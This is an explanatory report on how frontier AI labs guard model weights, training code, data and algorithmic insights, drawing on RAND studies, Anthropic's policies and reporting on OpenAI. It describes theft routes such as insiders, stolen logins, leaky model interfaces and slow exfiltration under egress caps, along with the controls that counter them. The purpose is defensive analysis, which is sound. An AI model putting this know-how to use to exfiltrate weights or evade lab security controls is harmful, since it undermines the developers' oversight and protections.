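# Secrecy inside frontier AI labs: access controls, informal norms and industrial espionage

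## What do AI labs have that is worth stealing?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Anyone with an account can use their models, but the labs keep much of the work behind them secret. They rely on access controls for files and systems, on contracts, and on informal norms about who may discuss what. The secrecy protects a commercial lead, and it has also become a national security matter as governments have come to treat advanced AI as a strategic technology. Those who might want to breach it range from departing engineers to foreign intelligence services.

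A lab makes a large language model in stages. In pre-training, engineers gather an enormous body of text and train a neural network to predict it one fragment (a "token") at a time. Further training turns the network into a useful assistant, which the lab then runs for its customers, a step called inference. Each stage leaves something a thief could use. The model weights are the learned numbers inside the network. The training code is the software that builds, trains and tests models, including configurations and experiment scripts. The pre-training data are the text the model first learns from, with the filters and mixing proportions used to prepare it. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and they can be found in code, in documents or in a researcher's memory.

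These four assets overlap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counts both an idea and its working implementation as an insight, so a thief who copies training code also gets many insights. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, according to the study. The assets still differ greatly in size and in what else a thief would need in order to use them.

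### Weights, code and data

Weights attract the most attention because whoever has them can avoid nearly all the expense of making a model. An earlier RAND study on protecting weights (2024) makes this case. Weights combine the computation, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training, and anyone who wanted to reproduce them without stealing would have to assemble all of these again. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computation) and reportedly cost $78 million to train. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost close to $200 million.

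According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training. RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $7 for a million words. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the thief would also need some machine-learning skill, but he called all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of producing the weights. He also pointed out that the lab loses control of how people use the model. It can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and the thief can train away any refusals the lab trained into the model.

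The main difficulty in stealing a model is its size. A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers) at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. RAND expected frontier models to grow well beyond the terabytes they already filled in 2024, and argued that their size makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or stop. Size also means that the price per token understates what a small-time thief would have to spend to run a stolen model. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding 2 terabytes of weights would take 25 of them, or fewer if the thief compressed the model. That cost would be trivial for a large company or a state, but not for a hobbyist.

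Stolen training code shows how a lab builds its model, including which settings its engineers chose, how they spread the work over thousands of chips, and which experiments they thought worth running. It doesn't include a working model, so to benefit from it a thief needs chips for training as well as inference, a large body of data, and engineers who can adapt the code to another company's machines. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines at 40 characters a line is about 2 megabytes, one millionth the size of the weights in the example above. All of a company's code together would be many times larger than one pipeline but still far smaller than the weights.

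Pre-training data can be bulkier than the weights. RAND reported a rumour that GPT-4's training data ran to more than 10 terabytes. But RAND also observed that labs often scrape such text from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can gather much of the same material without breaking in. It is harder to learn what a lab filtered out, how it removed duplicates and how much computer code it mixed with ordinary prose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore class methods of cleaning and curating data as algorithmic insights, but exclude raw datasets. They cite two public collections as examples. The Pile's makers used varied sources to give their 800-gigabyte set of texts breadth, and work with another collection, C4, showed that filtering decisions can materially change a model's performance. A thief with a lab's data would still need the code, engineers and chips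 for a full training run.

| Asset | Rough size | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes for one trillion parameters at two bytes each | Chips to run the model, its architecture, a few engineers |
| Pre-training data | 800 gigabytes for the Pile; by rumour, over 10 terabytes for GPT-4 | Chips for a full training run, training code, engineers |
| Training code | About 2 megabytes for 50,000 lines; more for a whole company | Chips for a full training run, data, engineers |
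| Algorithmic insight | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Engineers to apply it, and chips and data in amounts that depend on the insight |

### What know-how is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by the stage at which they apply. Some concern training itself, such as the finding that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text for a given amount of computation. Others apply after pre-training. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to train the model further. A third group makes finished models cheaper or better to run, for instance by having a small model draft text that a large one then checks.

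How many chips a thief needs depends on the technique stolen. A new pre-training method is of little direct use to someone who cannot afford a training run. A technique for improving a finished model may need only an openly released model and a small team, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think these later-stage insights deserve particular attention.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date needs about 2.8 times as much computation for the same result, and a lab two years behind needs eight times as much. This measures the value of know-how in general, but it is a weaker guide to the value of secrets, because much of the progress came from published research.

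The best-known estimate of what these secrets are worth comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that labs hold "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, but he named no case. He was also asking the US government for more help against industrial espionage, so the figure is best read as an insider's rough estimate.

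Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the two kinds of loot directly. Stolen weights work at once, but they are one model. A stolen method can improve every model that the thief trains afterwards. Had someone obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public, they argue, the thief would have had nothing to run on the first day and a lasting gain in the usefulness of every language model from then on. The gain depends on the means to exploit it, and a thief without chips, data and engineers would do better to sell the idea to somebody who has them. (How quickly each kind of loot loses its worth is a question for the later section on competition.)

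DeepSeek is the usual test case for how far know-how can replace chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the computation and budget, and they credit at least part of that to algorithmic innovation. They add that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who favours strict limits on chip exports to China, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek's results were not unusual. By his reckoning, the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year for everyone, and DeepSeek fit that trend.

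The two accounts differ on how much DeepSeek saved, but in both the company had many chips as well as good ideas. Amodei's wider argument was about export controls, but it also applies to theft. Better methods let any lab get more from each chip, yet at any given moment the lab with more chips can still train the better model. A rival that stole every method an American lab had would catch up in efficiency but remain behind in whatever depends on the quantity of hardware.

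### Why a valuable idea can be hard to guard

Nobody can protect every piece of know-how equally, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe six properties that a lab might use to decide what to guard and how. The first is complexity and size. Smaller and simpler insights are harder to secure because one person can memorise them. Another is access, meaning the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small research group may be able to keep an insight to itself, but a technique that engineers must build into running systems soon spreads to many more staff, any of whom might leak it.

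An insight's medium is the form in which it is held, and there is usually more than one. A training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, so a thief can copy the code, take the document or get a developer to talk. An insight's observability is how easily outsiders can work it out from the product. Once reasoning models were on sale, competitors could see the general idea, which is that the model works through a problem at length before it answers. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no trace that outsiders could find.

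The other two properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it keeps its value, which can be weeks or years depending on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else discovers it independently.

A lab would be fortunate if its most valuable insights were also the bulky, complicated ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and the ease of defending it, and their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Its central step fits on one line:

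softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, which are collected in the tables Q, K and V. Multiplying Q by K turned on its side (the ᵀ) scores how much each token matters to every other. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax function converts them into shares that add up to one, and multiplying by V blends the values in those shares. A competent researcher could explain this in casual conversation, and participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

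Nobody had to steal the mechanism, because Google researchers published it in 2017. It is an example of how compact a transformative idea can be, but it is not evidence of how often such ideas leak. The finding is the RAND team's judgement, drawn from 20 experts and a survey of the literature. Nobody has measured the correlation, and doing so would be hard because the insights that labs have guarded best are missing from the public record.

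### Who might try

RAND's 2024 study sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse. The scale grades each operation by its resources, so the same state might mount attacks at different levels against different targets. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
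| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hacker | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or industrial spies; also insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | State-backed group or intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

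The steps between levels are uneven. The budget grows a hundredfold from the fourth level to the fifth, and the frequency of operations drops just as sharply. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at the fourth level, while the fifth is limited to the handful they care about most. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can do. Many of the national security specialists among them said that most of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so outsiders have little evidence against which to check the top of the scale.

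The third level includes insiders, the employees and contractors who misuse legitimate access, although its figures, a team of ten and a million dollars, hardly describe them. A disgruntled researcher relies instead on a working login and perhaps a senior position. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. States can also use insiders, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or by getting an agent hired.

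Nevo illustrated insider risk to Rodriguez and Harris with a chief executive who is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees can be trusted, and lets them all read the full weights. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent (he rounded it to 37), so a leak is more likely than not. The 98 per cent is his own illustrative figure, and the calculation assumes the 50 people act independently. The real risk could be higher, because one recruiter might approach several of them, or lower, because colleagues watch each other. Still, the example shows why the number of people with access matters so much, even when all of them seem trustworthy.

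Insights are easier to steal than weights, which makes weaker attackers a greater concern. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several routes feasible even for the least capable attackers, including exposed login details, badly configured systems, former employees and tricking staff into helping. These routes succeed mainly because of mistakes by the lab. Insights are also harder to use than weights, and someone who steals a clever training method may only be able to sell it.

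### Barriers in machines and barriers in people

A lab can use both technical and social barriers against theft. Technical barriers stop accounts without permission from opening files. Social barriers discourage people who could pass information on from doing so, through contracts, rules, loyalty, and fear of dismissal or colleagues' disapproval.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, makes a similar distinction in its glossary. *Technical controls* are safeguards that an information system carries out mainly through its hardware, software or firmware, while *operational controls* are carried out mainly by people. Operational controls correspond only loosely to social barriers, since they include guards checking badges, which is unrelated to whether an engineer discusses work at a dinner party. According to a note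 in the glossary, NIST's main catalogue of controls no longer uses these categories because it is not always clear which one a control belongs to.

Most barriers inside AI labs depend on people as well as software. Software enforces the list of people who may open a restricted folder, but a manager decides who goes on the list, and everyone on it can describe the contents to a friend. Need-to-know, the principle that people see only the information their work requires, can be a custom within a team or a rule built into the file system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the custom as an early step towards formal compartments.

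Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could look up details of many projects unrelated to their own work (published by NDTV in late 2026 as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). OpenAI replied that the repository does not hold the weights or all of the code, and that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories under strict access controls. On both accounts, a technical barrier surrounded the code as a whole. Among employees with access, much depended on their not looking at other projects or not talking about what they saw.

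The density of the code may also have put off some would-be attackers in the past, according to NDTV, but AI agents can now sift that much material. This obscurity is neither a technical control nor a social one, and labs cannot count on it for much longer.

Weights are easier to protect with technical barriers than a lab's other assets are, partly because of their size and partly because, as RAND noted in 2024, most staff who use them never need to read the full file. Staff need answers from the model, and a system can supply those without letting anyone copy the weights. The next section describes how labs try to do this. Insights can't be protected in the same way, because researchers have to understand a technique to apply it. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's list of attack methods from weights to insights, they added six, most of which bypass the computer system: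 drawing an employee out in conversation, questioning someone who has left the company, reading a screen over a shoulder, and watching or listening from inside or outside the building.

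## How do labs protect model weights?

A model's weights are stored in a file or group of files, and a 2-terabyte set is too large for anyone to memorise or pass on in conversation. A lab can keep the weights on a few servers, count the copies and monitor outbound connections. But the lab also needs to use them all the time. RAND lists five settings in which a lab has to protect them: training, research on trained models, the company's own use, the public service, and the premises of outside organisations that run the model themselves. Customers expect the public service to be online at all hours, so a company can't cut a commercial model off from every network and has to protect the weights while the model sends out answers.

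### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels, one for each of the five attacker capacities in the previous section. A system at level 3, for instance, should be able to stop most attackers with the third capacity. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Encrypted weights, access only for relevant staff, a log of who opened the weights |
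| 2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for logging in, outside penetration tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, background checks |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware caps on outgoing data, encryption during use, physically separate storage |
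| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A fully isolated network or tamper-proof devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

RAND based the levels on expert judgement, interviewing about thirty specialists, including security staff from AI companies and government. It offered the levels as an aid to calibration, explicitly not as a compliance standard, and did not test them on a working lab.

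The simplest rule at Level 2 is that weights stay on servers and off laptops, because employees take laptops home, lose them and install software on them. On a server, the lab can require anyone accessing the weights to prove their identity with a hardware key (a small device that plugs into the computer), and can record every interaction in a log that nobody can edit. Level 2 still allows untracked copies on other servers inside the company if each copy meets the same rules. It also does not address the threat from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

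Researchers would notice level 3 much more, because they could no longer copy the weights for their own projects and the lab would restrict what each person may do with them. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel with capped output, at most 50 should have direct access inside an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

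From level 3 upwards, RAND also asks labs for independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A layer is independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed, and testers attack each one separately. Higher levels require more layers because state agencies keep stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, and one of these may suddenly defeat a whole layer.

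In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. RAND's experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely accepted the measures for levels 1 and 2, but their opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that the level 3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. If a lab announced that it had reached level 4, outsiders would learn much more about its equipment than about which attacks would fail.

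### Storage, approval and interfaces

Central storage comes first because the other controls depend on it. A lab that doesn't know how many copies of its weights exist can't limit the data leaving each one or check who opens it, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. At level 3, the lab keeps the weights on dedicated machines in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for the public service. Several people, including an executive such as the head of security, must approve any additional full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

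Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company controls everyday access to its model weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must then authorise the request at the time it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited period, so a thief who later takes over the account cannot use it.

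Nevo's example of fifty employees, each 98 per cent certain to be trustworthy, shows roughly how much requiring a second person helps. The chance that at least one of the fifty would leak is about 64 per cent. The chance that at least two would is about 26 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other. This calculation again treats the employees as independent. It also assumes that an honest approver reads each request properly, which a busy colleague with dozens of requests a week may not do.

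An attacker might also change the software that guards the weights. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve any change to that software, with no emergency command that skips the check. Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had hijacked two employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one, approve it from the other and put it into effect while both employees slept.

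Labs can use approvals to limit who has access to model weights, and interfaces to limit what those people can do with them. At RAND's security level 3, even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND describes three arrangements that would still let them work.

In one design, the security team approves a short list of functions for using the model. The public service takes text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further get two more functions. One takes numerical inputs and returns the output of the network's last layer. The other takes gradients, which indicate how that output should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the inputs. The researchers never see the numbers in between.

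Choosing safe functions is hard. A function that returns a single weight by its position can leak the whole model, because a program can call it a trillion times. RAND gives a less obvious example, a function that scores the model with any formula the user supplies. An engineer could write a formula whose score reveals the weights.

Another arrangement lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server but limits how much data they can take out. The last gives them complete freedom inside an isolated room, with no network, no working USB ports and a check for devices at the door. This suits unusual experiments, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many people. It also assumes that people can take out very little in memory or on paper, and RAND expects that it will get harder to be sure nobody has brought in a device.

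These rules conflict with normal practice. RAND pointed out that much existing work, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a network), gives users the full weights and so satisfies none of the three arrangements.

### Encryption during use

Encrypting weights in storage or in transit doesn't protect them while they are in use. A chip must decrypt the weights to compute an answer, and an intruder who controls the server may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read.

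In the design RAND recommends for weights, a sealed environment generates the encryption key and never releases it. The environment runs only code that reviewers have audited and digitally signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the response, but it has no function for sending out the weights or the key. An intruder elsewhere on the server would find only encrypted data. A mistake in the approved code or a flaw in the chip could still expose the weights.

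RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, they did not consider it ready for production on AI chips, and the versions then available for those chips did not protect against physical tampering. For level 5, RAND proposed going further by keeping the weights only inside a tamper-proof box that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device like this.

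### How slow is slow enough?

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network, so files as large as model weights take a long time to steal. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab allows 1 megabyte a second to leave. The 2 terabytes of weights from the previous section would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, and a security team could notice the theft in that time. A 400-kilobyte file of training code would take less than half a second, which is too short for the team to notice.

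Twenty-three days is also too long an estimate, because a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with each weight cut to 4 bits, a quarter of the 16 bits in this example. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and some of these alone, perhaps a quarter of the weights, might be dangerous.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
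|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| All the weights, cut to 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 6 days |
| A quarter of the weights, cut to 4 bits | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours |
| Training code | 400 kilobytes | 0.4 seconds |

RAND therefore advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Its suggested caps are far below 1 megabyte a second. At level 4, it says the data leaving a protected installation each year should not exceed a small fraction of the size of the weights, for example 5 per cent. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. At that rate, it would take twenty years to copy out the whole file and five years to copy out the 4-bit version. The lab enforces the cap in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry data any faster, so that an intruder can't lift it by changing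 a setting.

A cap on output also limits customers' answers, which leave by the same route. At roughly four characters to a token, 3 kilobytes a second allows about 800 tokens a second, shared among everyone who uses that installation. A popular service would need far more. The lab could build more installations, each with its own cap, but a thief who had broken into several could take a different part of the weights from each. This helps explain the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts over output limits. Some thought the limits incredibly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate work.

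Limits for researchers raise a similar problem. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than forty years to remove the 4-bit version of the example model, but all 50 accounts together could do it in ten months. Elsewhere, RAND suggests a total for this kind of access of under 1 per cent of the weights a year, and the accounts' combined 600 gigabytes a year would be thirty times that. One intruder with many of the researchers' logins is a more likely threat than a conspiracy of all 50.

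An egress limit by itself only delays a theft. Somebody has to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off, and if a thief sends data slowly enough, the traffic may blend in with ordinary use. The limit also doesn't stop a person from carrying out a disk, so the stricter levels add guards and searches and ban phones near the machines.

### What Anthropic says it has done

The most detailed public account from a lab comes from Anthropic, which introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's level 3, despite the similar name.

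Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls but describes only some of them. These include the two-person rule and a list of approved programs, which are the only ones company computers can run. The company also requires extra review for some changes to sensitive code and uses Claude to help check routine changes. Both Anthropic and RAND list honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when somebody opens it. Many of RAND's experts thought honeypots were ineffective.

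Anthropic presents its egress limits as the control most specific to protecting weights. It calls them "preliminary" and does not publish the rate. It expected to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time", so they were not yet that low in May 2025. Work on the limits had already helped its engineers detect intrusions, because they first had to find out what data left the company's systems and why.

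Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and state-backed programmes that attack many targets at once with known methods. It does not cover a state that singles out Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups that Anthropic thinks have comparable resources. The standard includes "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

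ASL-3 does not commit the company to stopping the employees best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule makes theft harder for them, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against them. But RAND's level 3 makes no such distinction among insiders, so it is stricter than ASL-3 in this respect.

How well the controls work is harder to establish. Outside auditors examined the early design and suggested improvements, and Anthropic holds several standard security certificates, including ISO 27001. These certificates show that a company runs a recognised security programme, but not where it falls on RAND's scale. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside its own target of 5 to 10 per cent. It listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do. That admission makes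 the account more believable, but it also means that some of the hundred controls did not apply everywhere in May 2025.

Protecting weights also depends on partners that run a lab's models on their own machines, because a thief could steal the same complete weights from a partner as from the lab. Anthropic requires such partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including approval by several people for code changes and safeguards against insiders.

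### Promises and who checks them

By the time RAND published its security levels in 2024, several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2023, had issued frameworks that tied security to their models' abilities. RAND noted that these frameworks often named the attackers a lab should resist but did not yet include concrete plans for resisting them.

Anthropic explains that the original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded certain abilities, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights, and it would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and recast some safeguards, including RAND's level 4, as recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research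 organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any protection already in place.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model: those that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate AI research. For the first kind, Anthropic's own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security and to collect and analyse logs of all critical development work, partly to catch dishonest insiders.

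The columns differ in whether the security could stop states or only criminals. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer holds back while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is stronger for pausing than for security, because a lab that pauses loses ground to its rivals, while a lab that secures its weights also protects its own investment. Still, the stricter measures slow researchers down, so a company that adopted them alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. The policy therefore makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic aims to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. If it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development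 and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

Anthropic mostly checks itself. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and a designated officer approve each report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good enough. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of the risk reports themselves. The policy requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge it. The company chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities. They don't have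 to be experts in computer security, so a review could meet every requirement without testing the company's defences by trying to steal the weights.

### What level have labs reached?

Anthropic's policy doesn't show how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI protect their weights. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 30 May 2025, includes an estimate for the industry. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to adopt RAND's security level 5 within three years.

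She thought that most frontier labs were just finishing level 2 and moving towards a solid level 3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4, while some others were still "at a much lower security point". She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops, though she expected labs to stop this. Any lab that allowed it was breaking the clearest rule of level 2, whatever other protections it had.

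Thiergart called this her own estimation and said that the real levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She did not give a level for any individual lab or describe her method. Her estimate deserves to be taken seriously because her work brings her into contact with the companies, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security and might be inclined to stress the shortfall. Anthropic's account from the same month is consistent with her estimate but does not confirm it, since Anthropic did not grade itself on RAND's scale.

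The estimate is more than a year old, and labs may have improved since. If it was roughly right at the time, most labs were still working on defences against criminals and insiders, at least one level below what RAND recommends for defending against an ordinary operation by a leading state agency. Level 5 was even further away, and Thiergart listed whether a lab at that level could keep running its models for customers as an open research question.

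## Who can see the training code and data?

Most staff at a lab never need to open the model weights, but many of its engineers and researchers have to read the training code, and some change it every day. If a training run stalls overnight, for example, the engineer on duty might read the error log, the configuration file and the code that feeds data to the chips, and trace the fault to a library another team changed the week before. By the time she has repaired it, tested the repair on a small model and restarted the run, she has seen the model's architecture, its main settings and part of the data pipeline. The lab could bar her from some of those files, but it would then have to wake someone with wider access to fix the fault.

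The measures RAND recommends for protecting weights don't help much with code. An interface can return a model's answers without showing anyone the weights, but engineers have to see the code to edit it. The rule that weights stay off laptops is also hard to extend to code, because programmers usually work on copies. With Git, the most widely used software for tracking changes to code, an engineer normally starts by copying the whole repository, including its earlier versions, so a thief making a copy can look like a new employee starting work.

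Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that copies also accumulate on researchers' own devices and in email attachments, shared documents and abandoned repositories, and they doubt that a lab could ever isolate its insights completely. Code tends to contain passwords and access keys left in by mistake. According to a figure they cite from RAND's 2024 study, 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub, a popular code-hosting service, include an unprotected secret of this kind. At that rate, a repository with 100,000 changes would have about 550 that contain one. A careful lab may do much better than GitHub users in general, but a thief who can only read its code may still find passwords or keys that open other systems.

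### Roles, repositories and logs

The basic tool is role-based access, which ties permissions to jobs. Someone who joins the team that runs finished models gets the permissions for that team's role. If roles are narrow, a thief with a recruiter's password can't read any training code, and a curious engineer can't browse other projects. But everyone in a role can still copy whatever they have access to, and people who change teams may keep their old permissions because nobody remembers to remove them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend role-based access from level 2 of their scale for insights, which runs from 1 to 5 like RAND's scale for weights. At level 3, the system also checks the person's project, location and computer, so the right password wouldn't work on an unapproved laptop.

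How narrowly a role can limit access to code depends on how the code is divided into repositories. GitHub, for example, grants permission to read a repository as a whole, so if a company keeps all its code in one, anyone who may read some of it may read all of it. A company can move a sensitive project to a separate repository with its own list of readers, but code from different projects still has to run together. The RAND team suggests having software assemble the sensitive pieces only when a job runs and delete the assembled copy afterwards. An engineer could then use a colleague's method without reading it, though she might need to read it to find out why a job failed.

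Temporary privileges are better at limiting the damage from a stolen account than at stopping a dishonest employee. Suppose 200 engineers each need administrator rights over a training cluster for two hours a week. If they hold those rights permanently, a thief can use any of the 200 accounts at any time. If they hold them only for the two hours, an average of two or three accounts have the rights at any moment (200 × 2 ÷ 168). The thief could still request the rights in the victim's name, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the system to tie each grant to a specific reason, such as a repair ticket, and record what the person does with the rights. An insider with a genuine ticket would still be granted them.

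Access logs record who opened what, but they don't block access. Software can check them against each person's usual behaviour and raise an alarm when something looks odd. Odd behaviour is harder to spot in research than in, say, payroll, because a researcher who starts a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files for good reasons. Logs probably deter insiders most, since insiders know that their own names will appear, while an outsider with a stolen login leaves the victim's name. At level 4, the RAND team adds storage that nobody can overwrite, so that an administrator can't erase the record, and a distinctive mark in each copy of the most important data, so that the lab can trace a leaked copy to the person or team who received it.

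Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented lab to show how such controls combine. One team has a training recipe that saves much computation. Dr Chen, on the data selection team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What a thief who controls her account can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a shared chat channel | The recipe |
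| 1 | She opens the other team's repository and reads the recipe | The recipe and every other team's work |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| 3 | An authorised researcher prepares a summary and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams would set off an alarm |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark identifying her copy | The same, even if the thief controls all of her team's servers |
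| 5 | Staff carry the summary by hand between isolated buildings | The same, with no network link to the other team |

The largest change comes at level 2, where one stolen account no longer gives access to every team's work. The only new technology this requires is a restricted repository, but it also takes up managers' time. The example is an easy case because a summary can answer Chen's question and the other team's leader knows which details to leave out. A researcher who doesn't yet know what she is looking for would learn much less from a summary.

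The RAND team labels the level 1 version "current best practice". In that version, the hypothetical lab has secure logins and encrypted messages, but every employee can read every insight.

### OpenAI's shared repository

Anyone with code access at OpenAI could look up unrelated projects, including sensitive ones, in the company's single shared repository, or monorepo, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for a November 2026 article carried by NDTV. They also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack, and that some employees feared a determined intruder could find crucial information there.

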